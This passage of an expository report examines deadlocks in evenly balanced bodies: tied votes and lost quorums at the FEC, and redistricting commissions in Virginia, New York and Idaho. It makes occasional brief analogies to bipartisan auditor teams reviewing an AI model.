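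Dissenting from Randolph's opinion, Judge Cornelia Pillard argued that the majority had looked at the wrong stage of the process. The word "may" applies to the FEC's decision to sue, at the end, but this case had stopped at the first vote. The Act says that the FEC "shall" investigate if the commissioners find reason to believe, and Pillard regarded that finding as a legal judgment that courts had reviewed many times. She thought the three commissioners were plainly wrong because they looked only at the balance sheet and ignored the planning documents and the evasive witnesses.

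Pillard also pointed out that nobody had asked for so broad a ruling. The FEC had told the court that its decisions not to prosecute, "unlike those of most agencies", were open to review. The majority had a good argument that judges are badly placed to decide how an agency should spend its budget, but Congress gave complainants a right to sue over dismissals, and that right does little for them if the FEC can defeat it with a sentence about resources.

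### Citing limited resources as well as the law

The ruling gave blocking commissioners a reason to mention resources in every statement they wrote. A week later, in a statement reproduced by Election Law Blog, Weintraub predicted that her colleagues would escape review by adding "a few newly conjured magic words" about their discretion. A month after the ruling, CREW (2018) told the court that commissioners already cited discretion in every statement finding no reason to believe a violation had occurred. CREW was asking for a rehearing, so it had an incentive to put the problem strongly.

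The next major case concerned a 2014 complaint by CREW that New Models, another nonprofit group, should have registered as a political committee in 2012. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2019) described the blocking commissioners' explanation as a lengthy analysis of the statute and case law. The commissioners had added that an investigation would be a poor use of the FEC's limited resources, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in April 2021 that this was enough to prevent judicial review. According to the FEC's summary, a court can review a dismissal only if it rests solely on an interpretation of the law.

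In December 2022 the full court refused CREW's request to rehear the case. In opinions published with that refusal, Judges Neomi Rao and Millett took opposite views of what Congress had wanted (Rao and Millett, 2022). Rao, who had written the 2021 decision, held that it did not matter how much of the commissioners' statement dealt with law and how much with discretion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Divided D.C. Circuit Reaffirms F.E.C.'s Enforcement Discretion* (2022) reports that she also attributed any difficulty in getting the FEC to act to its design as a six-member commission.

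Judge Patricia Millett wrote in dissent that the ruling let a minority of an agency make law without supervision. She said it had become common to add a brief mention of discretion to a long legal analysis, and that the court had given the FEC a "Get Out of Judicial Review Free card". End Citizens United, a political committee that campaigns for limits on money in politics, reprinted the passage from a news report. By then, the committee was challenging the rule itself.

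In 2018, End Citizens United filed two complaints about Rick Scott's Senate campaign and a super PAC called New Republican. The commissioners tied 3–3 on both in May 2021 and closed the files. According to the FEC's account, the blocking commissioners invoked their discretion on the first complaint and gave only legal reasons on the second. In January 2024, a panel of the D.C. Circuit therefore refused to review the first dismissal, but it reviewed and upheld the second.

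The full court threw out that judgment in October 2024 and agreed to rehear the case. At the argument in February 2025, a lawyer for the FEC said that courts could review "purely legal" reasons but not a dismissal based even partly on discretion, according to End Citizens United. The FEC had taken a more modest position in the Commission on Hope case, but the court's ruling gave it a stronger one. The full court had still not ruled in July 2026, a delay that The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* (2026) called quite unusual for this court. Until it rules, the 2018 and 2021 decisions still bind lower courts.

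#### Deference after *Loper Bright*

The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may have made the blocking commissioners' legal reasoning easier to attack. Courts had for decades accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the decision requires them to decide for themselves what the statute means. The old practice had helped blocking commissioners in particular, since judges treat their statement as the FEC's own. In principle, courts should now defer less to three commissioners who read the Act too narrowly.

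*Loper Bright* probably has little practical effect. It does not help a complainant whose case the court refuses to review, and it offers little guidance on disputes over the FEC's own regulations or over how much evidence justifies an investigation.

Less than two weeks after *Loper Bright*, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FEC in an opinion by Pillard (2024). The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter enforcement, had alleged in a complaint that Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign illegally coordinated millions of dollars of spending with a super PAC, Correct the Record. The group's summary, *CLC v. FEC (Clinton/Correct the Record)* (2024), says the FEC must use reasonable standards in interpreting its coordination rules and reconsider the case. The ruling is weak evidence that *Loper Bright* changed anything, because the group had already won in the lower court under the old approach.

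A complainant who wins in court may still not get the fourth vote needed to proceed. In 2016 a district judge found that the FEC had acted contrary to law in dismissing a complaint about the American Action Network, a conservative group, and sent the case back. The commissioners tied again and voted 5–1 to close the file, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023). Their new statement of reasons took account of the judge's opinion but also incorporated the analysis from their first statement.

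### Refusing to close the file

Commissioners who wanted more enforcement also found a way to benefit from tied votes. By 2020 Democratic commissioners were refusing to vote for dismissal after a tie, which left complaints formally open. An open complaint has no statement of reasons for a court to defer to, and the FEC may not reveal that it has voted unless the accused consents. After 120 days the complainant can sue the FEC for failing to act. The FEC can defend such a suit only if four commissioners agree, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in a case about a group called Iowa Values.

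The same three commissioners could therefore block the FEC from dismissing a complaint and from defending itself in court. A judge who saw no sign of activity and heard nothing from the FEC might rule by default that the agency had failed to act. If another 30 days passed without action, the complainant could sue the accused directly, even though the Republican commissioners had blocked the FEC from pursuing the case.

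*Heritage Action for America v. Federal Election Commission*, a 2023 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes one such deadlock. Two Democrats and an independent voted to find reason to believe that Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group, had broken the law, and three Republicans voted against. The same six commissioners then split 3–3 on closing the file. In February 2021, the Campaign Legal Center sued over the delay, and the FEC did not appear in court.

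The best-documented example is 45Committee, a group that the Campaign Legal Center accused in 2018 of spending on the 2016 presidential election without registering. The centre sued the FEC in March 2020. On one day that June, the commissioners held five votes on the matter, including 2–2 ties on whether there was reason to believe the group had broken the law and on whether to defend the lawsuit. Every motion to dismiss the complaint failed on party lines. The judge did not know about these votes and ruled by default in November 2021 that the FEC had unlawfully failed to act.

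The FEC had 30 days to respond. On 7 December it held another vote on reason to believe, with three commissioners in favour, two against and one abstaining. It again failed to dismiss the complaint, and nobody told the court. 45Committee obtained a heavily redacted voting record through a freedom of information request and asked the judge to infer that the FEC had acted. The judge declined to speculate and in April 2022 allowed the Campaign Legal Center to sue 45Committee.

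That August, the month Lindenbaum took her seat, the commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint, which made all the earlier votes public. Those records led a different district judge to dismiss the private suit, and in October 2024 the D.C. Circuit agreed in *45Committee*. The court reasoned that the complainant had sued because the FEC had failed to act, and that holding a vote is an act whatever the result, so a 3–3 tie counted as much as a 4–2 decision to investigate.

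The ruling closed much of the route to a private suit, because one failed vote within the 30 days now blocks it. If the commissioners tie and decline to dismiss the complaint, the complainant can neither sue the accused nor challenge a dismissal, and may not know that a vote took place. A district court had held in 2023 that the FEC could not lawfully keep such votes secret, but the D.C. Circuit said that this question was not before it.

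Critics accused the Democratic commissioners of "weaponization" because they had in effect helped one side win a lawsuit against their own agency. CREW (2026) defended them in a brief supporting Giffords, a gun safety group that had used the same route against the National Rifle Association (NRA). CREW argued that a tie is not a dismissal, that the accused could have ended the secrecy by consenting to disclosure, and that the Democratic commissioners were responding to colleagues who worked against enforcement. It also said the judge in the Giffords case had known about the tied votes, unlike the judge who first ruled on 45Committee.

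The critics have a point about secrecy, because a default judgment depends on the judge believing that the FEC has not acted. But the Republican commissioners could also have disclosed more by letting the FEC appear in court to explain its votes. The 2–2 vote on defending the 45Committee suit did not need to be a party matter, and the available records do not always show what each side wanted.

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected the NRA's attempt to overturn Giffords's judgment against the FEC because the NRA had not been a party to the case, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026). The decision rested on who could appeal, so it did not endorse the tactic.

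### Empty seats as a stronger veto

Unlike a tied commission, one with fewer than four members cannot settle even the cases on which its members agree. Nobody has to justify the inaction, because without a vote there are no blocking commissioners to write a statement of reasons. Garrett lists four periods in which the commission lacked a quorum.

| Period without a quorum | Length | Commissioners left |
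|---|---|---|
| January to June 2008 | About six months | Two |
| August 2019 to June 2020 | About nine months | Three |
| July to December 2020 | About six months | Three |
| Since May 2025 | 19 months by December 2026 | Three, then two |

The earlier gaps came mostly from slow replacement of commissioners. In 2008 several temporary appointments had expired while the Senate was still considering nominees. The two remaining commissioners, one from each party, met in public to discuss candidates' questions but could not vote on the answers, and some campaign lawyers objected that the two had no authority even to hold these discussions. Between 2017 and 2019, three commissioners left without being replaced. President Trump had first nominated Trey Trainor in September 2017, but the Senate did not confirm him until May 2020. His arrival restored the quorum for only four weeks, until another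 commissioner resigned.

The 2025 loss of quorum was different because the president removed a member. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January to work for the vice president. At the end of that month Trump dismissed Weintraub, the Democratic chair, who had served since 2002 and whose term had long expired. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, left at the end of April, and Trainor resigned in October. If Weintraub had kept her seat, the commission would have had four members after Dickerson left, enough for a quorum until October.

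Weintraub and a group of Democratic senators called her removal illegal. The Act has no clause limiting the president's power to remove commissioners, so her claim is weaker than those of officials whose statutes include one. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two other boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, although statutes protected them from dismissal without cause. It then took up the wider question of whether such protections are constitutional in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

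If presidents can remove such officials at will, party balance depends on presidents' restraint. The three-seat cap on each party does not require a president to fill the other three seats, and he could appoint sympathetic independents to them if the Senate agreed. He could also leave the FEC without a quorum by removing enough opponents or not replacing members who leave. An audit team that needed auditors from both factions would have the same weakness if either faction could withdraw its auditors.

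The effects of the FEC's current lack of a quorum are easier to measure than the effects of ties. In the 12 months before May 2025, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). From then until early October 2026, it resolved no enforcement cases and approved no new penalties. Its backlog roughly doubled in a year, from 154 cases to 307. Staff still publish campaign finance reports and accept complaints, which campaigns continue to file against each other.

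The loss of a quorum has affected both parties. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House, asked whether she could use campaign funds to pay for childcare while she voted, and an official told her that the FEC could not issue advisory opinions. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat asked the agency to help stop AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterm elections. Shana Broussard, one of the two remaining commissioners, replied that it could not proceed. Conservative and liberal groups both have complaints pending, including one that accuses Trump of illegally controlling a super PAC called MAGA Inc. and another that accuses Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of misusing campaign money. MAGA Inc. denies wrongdoing.

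Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that the absence of enforcement had encouraged campaigns to push the limits of the law. His claim is plausible, but he is an advocate, and nobody can yet separate the effect of absent enforcement from the effect of a record-spending election. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, but this leaves enforcement with a department that answers to the president, which equal party seats were meant to avoid.

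Delay also ends cases permanently, because the five-year time limit keeps running while the FEC has no quorum. The limit for a violation from early 2021 had run out by early 2026, whether or not anyone had looked at it. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (December 2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that dozens of cases were likely to be dismissed. Hundreds of political figures, including the president, faced pending complaints.

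Private suits might fill some of the gap. Under *45Committee*, the FEC can block such a suit by voting on the complaint within 30 days of a court order, which it cannot do without a quorum. But the complainant would first have to persuade a judge that the FEC's delay was unlawful, and the judge might excuse an agency that had no power to act.

Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, and by early October the Senate had not held a hearing on either. If it confirmed both, the FEC would have two members from each party and could open an investigation only by a unanimous vote. The new commissioners would also inherit the backlog, as their predecessors did in June 2008. Garrett reports that the FEC returned to normal operations that year, but deadlocks also began to rise.

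## Virginia and New York: redistricting commissions that deadlocked

American states redraw their electoral districts every ten years, after the census, so that each district holds roughly the same number of people. The FEC can leave a complaint open for years, but a state needs a lawful map before candidates register for the next election, so if a redistricting commission deadlocks, someone else has to draw the districts.

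Virginia and New York each created an evenly balanced commission to stop one party from drawing maps for its own benefit. Both commissions deadlocked in their first redistricting cycle, after the 2020 census. Under Virginia's constitution, the job then passed to the state supreme court. New York's legislature, where Democrats controlled both chambers, drew its own map, and the state's highest court threw it out.

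### Sixteen commissioners and two sets of maps

Until 2020, Virginia's General Assembly drew the state's districts, so the majority party controlled redistricting. That November, voters approved a commission to draw them instead. Under the section of the state constitution titled *Virginia Redistricting Commission*, it has eight legislators and eight citizens. Party leaders in each chamber appoint the legislators, four from each party. The same leaders propose lists of citizens, and a panel of retired judges picks two from each list.

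To reach the General Assembly, a map needs the votes of six of the commission's eight legislators and six of its eight citizens. Each party had four seats in each group, so every map needed at least two legislators and two citizens from each party. A state Senate map also needs the votes of three of the commission's four senators, and a House of Delegates map needs three of its four delegates. Each party had two senators, so either party's two senators could block the Senate map even if the other fourteen members supported it.

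The General Assembly can accept or reject the commission's plan but cannot amend it. If the commission misses its deadlines, or the General Assembly rejects two plans, the Supreme Court of Virginia draws the districts.

FEC commissioners start from one recommendation by nonpartisan staff, but Virginia's commissioners hired separate Republican and Democratic lawyers and map-drawers. John Morgan drew maps for the Republicans and the firm HaystaqDNA drew them for the Democrats, and both were still listed on the agenda for the 20 October meeting (Virginia Redistricting Commission, 2021). The commissioners therefore had to agree on whose draft to start from before they could negotiate over any district. *Redistricting and the Virginia Supreme Court*, by the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), a nonprofit that tracks the state's politics, describes them as "unable or unwilling" to reconcile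 the two drafts.

At the start of October the commissioners could not even agree on which maps to show the public. Greta Harris, the Democratic co-chair, told a meeting that she was "at a loss as to how to go forward", VPAP reported.

The maps for the General Assembly were due on Sunday 10 October. Cardinal News (2021) reported that by the Friday before, the commissioners had been deadlocked for days over how to apply the Voting Rights Act, the federal law against diluting the votes of racial minorities. That morning the Democrats presented another map. Ryan McDougle, a Republican senator, said he could not start from a map he had only just seen. Marcus Simon, a Democratic delegate, moved to start from the Republican map for the House and the Democratic map for the Senate, with both open to revision. The motion failed 8–8 on party lines, according to the blog Bacon's Rebellion.

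Harris said some members were not sincere about wanting an agreement, and she walked out. Two of the three other Democrats still there followed, leaving the meeting without a quorum, as VPAP's *Commission Adjourns with No Maps* describes. The constitution allowed another 14 days, but the commission never sent the General Assembly a plan.

The commission also failed to agree on a congressional map. It released three statewide proposals in mid-October, and on 20 October its members agreed to adjourn until the co-chairs called them back. The Virginia Star's *Virginia Redistricting Commission Adjourns Indefinitely Without Completing Any Maps* (2021) reports that they would return only if one commissioner from each party jointly proposed a way forward. The last deadline passed on 8 November without a plan.

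### One map from two party nominees

The Supreme Court of Virginia now had to draw 151 districts, 11 for Congress and 140 for the General Assembly. State law required it to hire two special masters, outside experts who draft maps for a court, choosing one from each party's nominees. The law also required the two to "work together".

The Supreme Court of Virginia disqualified several of the first nominees for conflicts of interest, according to the American Redistricting Project, and asked for more names. On 19 November it unanimously appointed Bernard Grofman, a political scientist nominated by Democrats, and Sean Trende, an elections analyst nominated by Republicans. Its *Redistricting Appointment Order* (2021) made them officers of the court and required them to be neutral, regardless of which party had nominated them.

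Eighteen days later, Grofman and Trende delivered one map for each legislative chamber and one for Congress. Their *Redistricting maps* (2021) describes the three drafts as joint work. The Virginia Star's *Virginia Supreme Court Redistricting Map Drafts Shake Up Incumbents* quotes them as saying they "agreed on almost all issues initially" and settled the rest by friendly discussion.

Party leaders had chosen both special masters, just as they had chosen the commissioners, so a party nomination does not in itself make agreement impossible. But eight of the commissioners were legislators voting on districts that they or their colleagues would have to run in, whereas neither special master held office in Virginia. The special masters also had no veto. If they had disagreed, the justices could have taken one man's advice or found someone else, so neither could gain much by holding out. Agreement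 was also simpler for two people to reach than for sixteen commissioners meeting in public.

After two public hearings and thousands of written comments, Grofman and Trende submitted revised maps on 27 December. The court adopted them unanimously the next day.

The election results suggest that the maps were fairly balanced. Under the court's map, Virginia sends six Democrats and five Republicans to the US House, which gives Republicans 45% of the seats, and Republican candidates won 47% of the state's congressional vote in 2024, according to CityNews' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Democrats' redrawn US House maps* (2026). In 2023, in the first elections for the whole General Assembly on the new lines, Democrats won two-seat majorities in both chambers. A proportional result doesn't prove that a map is fair, because it also depends on where each party's voters live and who stands for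 election.

### New York's rival plans

New York voters created the state's ten-member commission by approving a constitutional amendment in 2014. The four party leaders in the legislature appoint eight members, and those eight choose the other two. During the debate on the amendment, a state senator warned that an evenly divided commission might "foster gridlock".

The amendment gave the commission two chances to produce a map that the legislature would accept. The New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Harkenrider v. Hochul* (2022), a ruling by the state's highest court, sets out the steps:

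1. The commission sends the legislature a plan by 15 January. If no plan has enough votes, it sends whichever plans received the most.
2. The legislature votes for or against, without amendments.
3. If the legislature rejects the plan, the commission has 15 days to send a second one, and no later than 28 February.
4. Only after the legislature rejects the second plan can it make amendments. A separate law limited the changes to 2% of the population of any district.

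The commission held its public hearings in 2021, but talks between the two sides broke down that winter. It split 5–5, and on 3 January 2022 it sent the legislature two plans, one from each party's delegation. Judge Shirley Troutman later noted that the plans' upstate districts were nearly identical. But the commission voted on whole plans, so this agreement did not help it adopt a map.

The legislature rejected both plans on 10 January. Two weeks later the commission announced that it was deadlocked and would not send another, although the final deadline was more than a month away. Within days Democrats in the legislature passed their own maps without consulting Republicans. A Senate brief later described such consultation as "time-wasting political theater". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the maps on 3 February.

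In 2021, New York's legislature asked voters to amend the constitution so that legislators could draw the maps if the commission failed to vote on a plan. Voters rejected the amendment by 54% to 45%, and the legislature then passed the same rule as an ordinary law. The commissioners who deadlocked in January 2022 therefore knew that, unless a court intervened, the map would go to a legislature in which Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats.

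### What the courts did with New York's map

A group of voters sued the day Hochul signed the maps. The trial judge voided the maps. An intermediate appeals court disagreed in part. It held that the 2021 law had validly filled a gap in the constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Harkenrider v. Hochul*, but it still struck down the congressional map as a partisan gerrymander, drawn to favour one party.

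On 27 April 2022 New York's Court of Appeals struck down the congressional and state Senate maps. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that the legislature could draw its own maps only after considering and rejecting two plans from the commission. Otherwise, she argued, partisans on the commission could hand the job to the legislature "merely by engineering a stalemate".

The court also upheld the finding that Democrats had gerrymandered the congressional map. The main evidence came from Trende, who had just finished his work in Virginia and was now an expert witness for the voters who sued. He compared the map with thousands of computer-drawn alternatives and called it an "extreme outlier" that probably cut the number of Republican seats from eight to four. He said it did this by packing Republicans into four districts and spreading the rest too thinly to compete.

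Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented, used the same simulations to argue the opposite. He wrote that the legislature's map was slightly better for Republicans overall than the simulated ones, and that the old 2012 map would also have produced only four Republican-leaning districts with 2020 census data. He also argued that the simulations ignored requests from Asian American groups in Brooklyn to keep their neighbourhoods together. Part of the dispute was over what to measure, since Wilson looked at the overall partisan lean and Trende stressed the loss of competitive seats. Auditors comparing an AI model's answers about rival politicians could have the same disagreement.

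The judges also disagreed about who should draw the replacement maps. Troutman agreed that the process had been unlawful but wanted the legislature to adopt one of the commission's two plans, with only small amendments. The majority gave the job to the trial judge and a special master, a neutral expert the judge had already hired, and accepted that the congressional and state Senate primaries would probably have to move to August. The trial judge approved the new maps on 20 May. That November Republicans won 11 of New York's 26 seats in the US House, up from eight of 27.

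#### The order to try again

In June 2022 another group of voters asked the courts to make the commission produce the second plan, which had been due since January. Three commissioners aligned with the Democrats did not oppose the request, but five on the other side did, arguing that the judge's map should last until after the 2030 census.

By the time the case reached the New York Court of Appeals, DiFiore had resigned and Wilson was chief judge. The court ruled for the voters, four to three, in *Matter of Hoffmann v. New York State Independent Redistricting Commission* (2023). The constitution allows a court to impose a map only "to the extent" that one is "required" to remedy a violation of law. Wilson reasoned that the 2022 election had required an emergency map but later elections did not, because the commission now had time to finish its work. The court ordered the commission to submit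 a second plan by 28 February 2024.

Judge Anthony Cannataro, who had been in the *Harkenrider* majority, now dissented. He argued that the court had already remedied the commission's failure and that the voters had sued too late. In his view, the result differed only because the court's membership had changed. Wilson replied that *Harkenrider* had not decided how long the judge's map should last. Whoever was right, commissioners weighing the consequences of a deadlock could not be sure how a court would treat it, because that depended partly on who the judges were.

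On 15 February 2024 the commission approved a congressional plan by nine votes to one. The legislature rejected it later that month and passed its own map, which made fairly modest changes to the commission's lines. Hochul signed it, and Republican leaders chose not to sue.

### Whether the default explains the deadlocks

| | Virginia, 2021 | New York, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Sixteen | Ten |
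| Votes needed for a map | Six of eight legislators and six of eight citizens | Seven |
| The legislature's power over a plan | Accept or reject | Accept or reject twice, then amend |
| Who took over after the deadlock | The state supreme court | The legislature, until the courts voided its maps |

Negotiators usually compare an offer with what they will get if the talks fail. For New York's Democratic appointees, the alternative to a compromise was a map drawn by Democrats. This explanation fits the account of their Republican colleagues, who said the two sides had already agreed on many districts when the Democrats refused to continue unless the talks were based on Democratic maps.

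That is one side's account, and Republicans also gave up early. Judge Jenny Rivera, another dissenter in *Harkenrider*, cited a news report that the lead Republican commissioner had considered sending the same two plans again, but decided he would rather the legislature start its own process than spend another week voting down unchanged maps. That is an odd choice for someone who feared a one-party map, unless he expected a court to strike it down.

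The Democratic appointees would still have had little reason to compromise under a different default. Even if the commission had agreed on every line, the legislature could have rejected two plans and then amended the second. The 2% limit on amendments was an ordinary law, and the legislature overrode it when it passed its own maps. The commission's weak position probably mattered as much as the rule for what followed a deadlock.

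Rivera's main objection was that *Harkenrider* moved the incentive for deadlock to the minority party, whose appointees gain by making the commission fail if failure leads to a court-drawn map. DiFiore answered that a court could order commissioners to do their duty, and that they might even be replaced. The commissioners' behaviour after 2022 supports Rivera's point. Their deadlock had led to a court-drawn map that turned out well for Republicans, and five of them went to court to keep it.

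The 2023 ruling left neither side with much to gain from another failure, and the 9–1 vote followed. That vote is the best evidence in either state that changing the default can change how commissioners vote, but it was a single vote on one map instead of three. The commissioners also had a recent court-drawn map to work from, which they lacked in 2021.

Virginia is harder to explain in this way. Both parties lost control of the map if the commission deadlocked, which should have encouraged a deal. Perhaps it didn't because the two sides expected different things from the court. Many of its seven justices had taken their seats while Republicans controlled the legislature. Some Democrats suggested that Republicans were not negotiating in good faith because they thought the court leaned conservative, according to The Virginia Star's *Poised to Miss First Deadline, Virginia Redistricting Commission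 Collapses* (2021). The vote of 8 October fits this suspicion, since Republicans turned down an offer that would have given each party the starting map for one chamber.

McDougle was reluctant for a simpler reason. He had seen the Democrats' map only that morning. The Democrats walked out and ended the meeting, although they had more reason to fear the court, which looks more like exasperation than strategy. The commissioners also had a real legal disagreement about the Voting Rights Act, much like the FEC's disputes over which groups must register as political committees. If some Republicans were counting on friendly justices, they miscalculated, because the court insisted on neutral special masters and adopted their joint maps.

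New York's earlier history partly supports the idea that the threat of a court-drawn map can produce a deal. Before 2014 its legislature drew the maps and often could not agree on them. In 1992 a federal court prepared a congressional plan that would take effect unless legislators adopted a state court's plan, which they promptly did. In 2002 they passed a plan soon after a federal court had imposed one. In 2012 they failed to agree, and the court's map went into use. The threat seems to encourage agreement without guaranteeing it, and it works less well if one party likes the court's map.

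Wang and Sippy compared redistricting commissions and found less partisan bias where a commission had the final say, where a balanced process included several nonpartisan members, or where courts could impose binding review. Legislatures frequently undermined commissions that could only advise them. New York's commission was advisory, and the legislature set aside its work in 2022 and, to a lesser extent, in 2024.

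An audit team split between two factions would face New York's original problem if an official from one faction broke its ties. That faction's auditors could refuse every compromise and let their ally decide whether the AI model was safe to use.

### Redrawing the maps in mid-decade

In 2025 President Trump encouraged Republicans in Texas to redraw their congressional districts five years early to protect the party's narrow majority in the US House. Other states followed. By May 2026, CityNews reported, Republicans also stood to gain from new maps in Florida, Missouri, North Carolina, Ohio and Tennessee, and Democrats from new maps in California and Utah.

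Democrats controlled Virginia's General Assembly but could not pass a new map themselves, because the state constitution gave that job to the commission. They proposed an amendment to suspend the commission process temporarily and let legislators redraw the congressional districts. Their map would have favoured Democrats in 10 of the 11 districts. Voters approved the amendment on 21 April 2026 with 51.7% of the vote, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting plan*, after the two sides spent nearly $100 million on advertising.

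On 8 May, the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled four to three to annul the vote. The state constitution requires the General Assembly to approve an amendment twice, with a House of Delegates election in between. According to Shore Daily News' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Redistricting Referendum* (2026), legislators first approved this amendment after early voting in the 2025 election had begun, and the majority held that this was too late. Chief Justice Cleo Powell, dissenting, argued that the election took place on Election Day and that the legislators had met the requirement.

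The state also argued that the court should not review the amendment after people had voted on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Virginia Supreme Court Voids Virginia Gerrymander* (2026) notes that the state had earlier argued against review before the vote, and that the majority would not let the state take both positions. Grofman and Trende's map therefore stays in place for the November 2026 elections.

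Few of the people involved defended or attacked the commission on its record. Don Scott, the Democratic speaker of the House of Delegates, said voters had wanted to fight back against a "Trump power grab", which was not a criticism of the 2021 map. Two prominent Republicans, Jason Miyares and Eric Cantor, praised the ruling and reminded Virginians that they had voted in 2020 to stop politicians from choosing their own voters. The commission played no part in the dispute. Only the 2021 congressional map depended on the ruling. The amendment would have suspended the commission's role temporarily, and the constitution calls for a new commission with the 2030 census.

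The next commissioners may argue less about districts for minority voters, one source of the 2021 deadlock, because the US Supreme Court severely narrowed the Voting Rights Act in 2026. Any agreement on those districts would probably be closer to the Republican view.

New York did not redraw its map before the 2026 elections. Democrats proposed an amendment to allow mid-decade redistricting, but the state's constitution requires two successively elected legislatures to pass an amendment before voters can approve it, so it could not take effect in time. In January 2026 a state trial judge ordered the commission to redraw the district that includes Staten Island, ruling that it diluted the votes of Black and Latino residents. The US Supreme Court put that order on hold in March, and the legislature's 2024 map remained in use.

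## Redistricting commissions that avoided or broke a tie

Idaho's redistricting commission has six members, three from each party, and needs four votes to adopt a map, the same numbers as the FEC. It has still produced maps after each of the last three censuses, although in 2011 this took two sets of commissioners.

Idaho's rules differ from the FEC's in other ways. The *Constitution of the State of Idaho* (Idaho Legislature) gives one appointment each to the leaders of the two largest parties in each chamber and to the two state party chairs, so each party gets three seats. If any of these leaders or chairs fails to appoint someone within 15 days, the state supreme court fills the seat, so a party cannot disable the commission by leaving its seats empty. Serving officials cannot be commissioners, and commissioners cannot sit in the legislature for five years afterwards. According to the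 Brennan Center's *50 State Guide to Redistricting* (2019), state rules also exclude recent lobbyists, elected officials and party officers. The commissioners must deliberate in public and file their maps within 90 days.

### Idaho's two commissions of 2011

By 6 September, its deadline, the 2011 commission was arguing over only a few areas, chiefly Ada County, which includes Boise. The Spokesman-Review's *Panel fails to draw districts by deadline* reports that Lorna Finman, a Republican, and Julie Kane, a Democrat, tried to mediate. Early that day they agreed on a plan for North Idaho that all their colleagues praised, but the commissioners would not vote on one region without a deal on the rest. In the afternoon another Republican, Lou Esposito, called the Democrats' plan for Ada County "an abomination", and the deadline passed without a map.

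The commissioners also disagreed about how many votes they needed. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Criteria governing plans*, a legislative map can split voting precincts, or join counties that no highway connects, only if five commissioners agree that they cannot finish otherwise. Five votes require at least two members from each party, so any two commissioners could block such a map under this rule. Four votes require only one member to cross over. The Republicans insisted on following the 2009 rules. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Redistricters decry 'unnecessary law' that led first panel to impasse*, the Democrats called them unconstitutional because the state constitution requires only four votes.

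Ben Ysursa, Idaho's secretary of state, expected the state supreme court to order the commissioners back to work. The court held that it had no authority to do so because they had adopted no plan for it to review, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Idaho court tosses both redistricting challenges*. It allowed Ysursa to convene a new commission instead. State law barred the old members from serving again, the Associated Press' *Second try for redistricting* (2011) reported, so by default the deadlock removed all six commissioners, and party leaders had to replace them.

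The original commissioners agreed on maps on 23 September, 17 days after their deadline. According to Ballotpedia's *Redistricting in Idaho after the 2010 census*, the maps had no legal standing, and four of the commissioners presented them to their successors as a recommendation.

The replacement commission finished in about a month. It voted unanimously to waive the precinct and highway rules, and all six members said the ban on splitting precincts made no sense. It then adopted a legislative map 6–0 and a congressional map 4–2. Randy Hansen, a Republican member, told reporters that seeing the weaknesses in the earlier plan had helped the group develop its own ideas quickly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Second Redistricting Commission Agrees on Legislative Map* (2011).

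Both commissions had the same voting rules, so the rules cannot explain why one failed and the other succeeded. The new members had a nearly finished map to look at, and they agreed about the laws that had divided their predecessors. The late deal suggests that the original commissioners were closer to agreement than they appeared at their last public meeting. Losing their seats may have made them more flexible, or they may just have needed more time.

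#### Punishing commissioners for agreeing

In January 2012 the Idaho Supreme Court struck down the new legislative map because it split too many counties. Before the commissioners could meet to revise it, two Republican leaders tried to dismiss Hansen and a fellow Republican, Dolores Crow. *Justices nix GOP leaders' redistricting lawsuit* (Miller, 2012) reports that one complaint was that the two commissioners had voted with the Democrats. Lawerence Denney, the speaker of the Idaho House, had appointed Crow and said she "gave too much away". The rejected map would have put Denney in a five-way race against other Republican legislators.

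The state's attorney general and secretary of state, both Republicans, argued that party leaders had no legal right to remove commissioners. The court dismissed the leaders' lawsuit, and two days later the commission approved a revised map, again by six votes to none.

If Denney had won, every later commissioner would have known that they could lose their seat for compromising. Party leaders would then have held the mutual veto, with commissioners casting the votes. Auditors drawn from two factions would be in a similar position if their factions could recall them before they signed a report.

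### Idaho's commission in 2021

In August 2021 Denney, who had become secretary of state, issued the order that set up the next commission. Its members split into three pairs, each with one Democrat and one Republican who knew the region they were drawing. The Idaho Commission for Reapportionment's *Final Report* (2021) says they agreed to "meet in the middle" of the state and merged the three regional maps into one draft. They published this draft before holding four weeks of public hearings around the state.

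All six members voted for the final legislative map. The congressional map passed four to two after a narrow disagreement. Bart Davis, the Republican co-chair, wanted to split Ada County so that the state's two districts had exactly the same population. Dan Schmidt, the Democratic co-chair, and Nels Mitchell, another Democratic appointee, preferred a plan that kept every county whole and left a difference of 102 people between the districts, in a state of 1.8 million. Amber Pence, whom the House Democratic leader had appointed, voted with the three Republicans, according to the Idaho Commission for Reapportionment's *Minutes* (2021).

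Schmidt and Mitchell explained their reasons in a minority report, where they agreed that the majority had not acted to protect a party or an incumbent. They then voted with everyone else to adopt the commission's final report.

| Commission | Legislative map | Congressional map |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4–2, struck down and later replaced | 4–2 |
| 2011, original members | None by the deadline | None by the deadline |
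| 2011–12, replacement members | 6–0, struck down; revised map 6–0 | 4–2 |
| 2021 | 6–0 | 4–2 |

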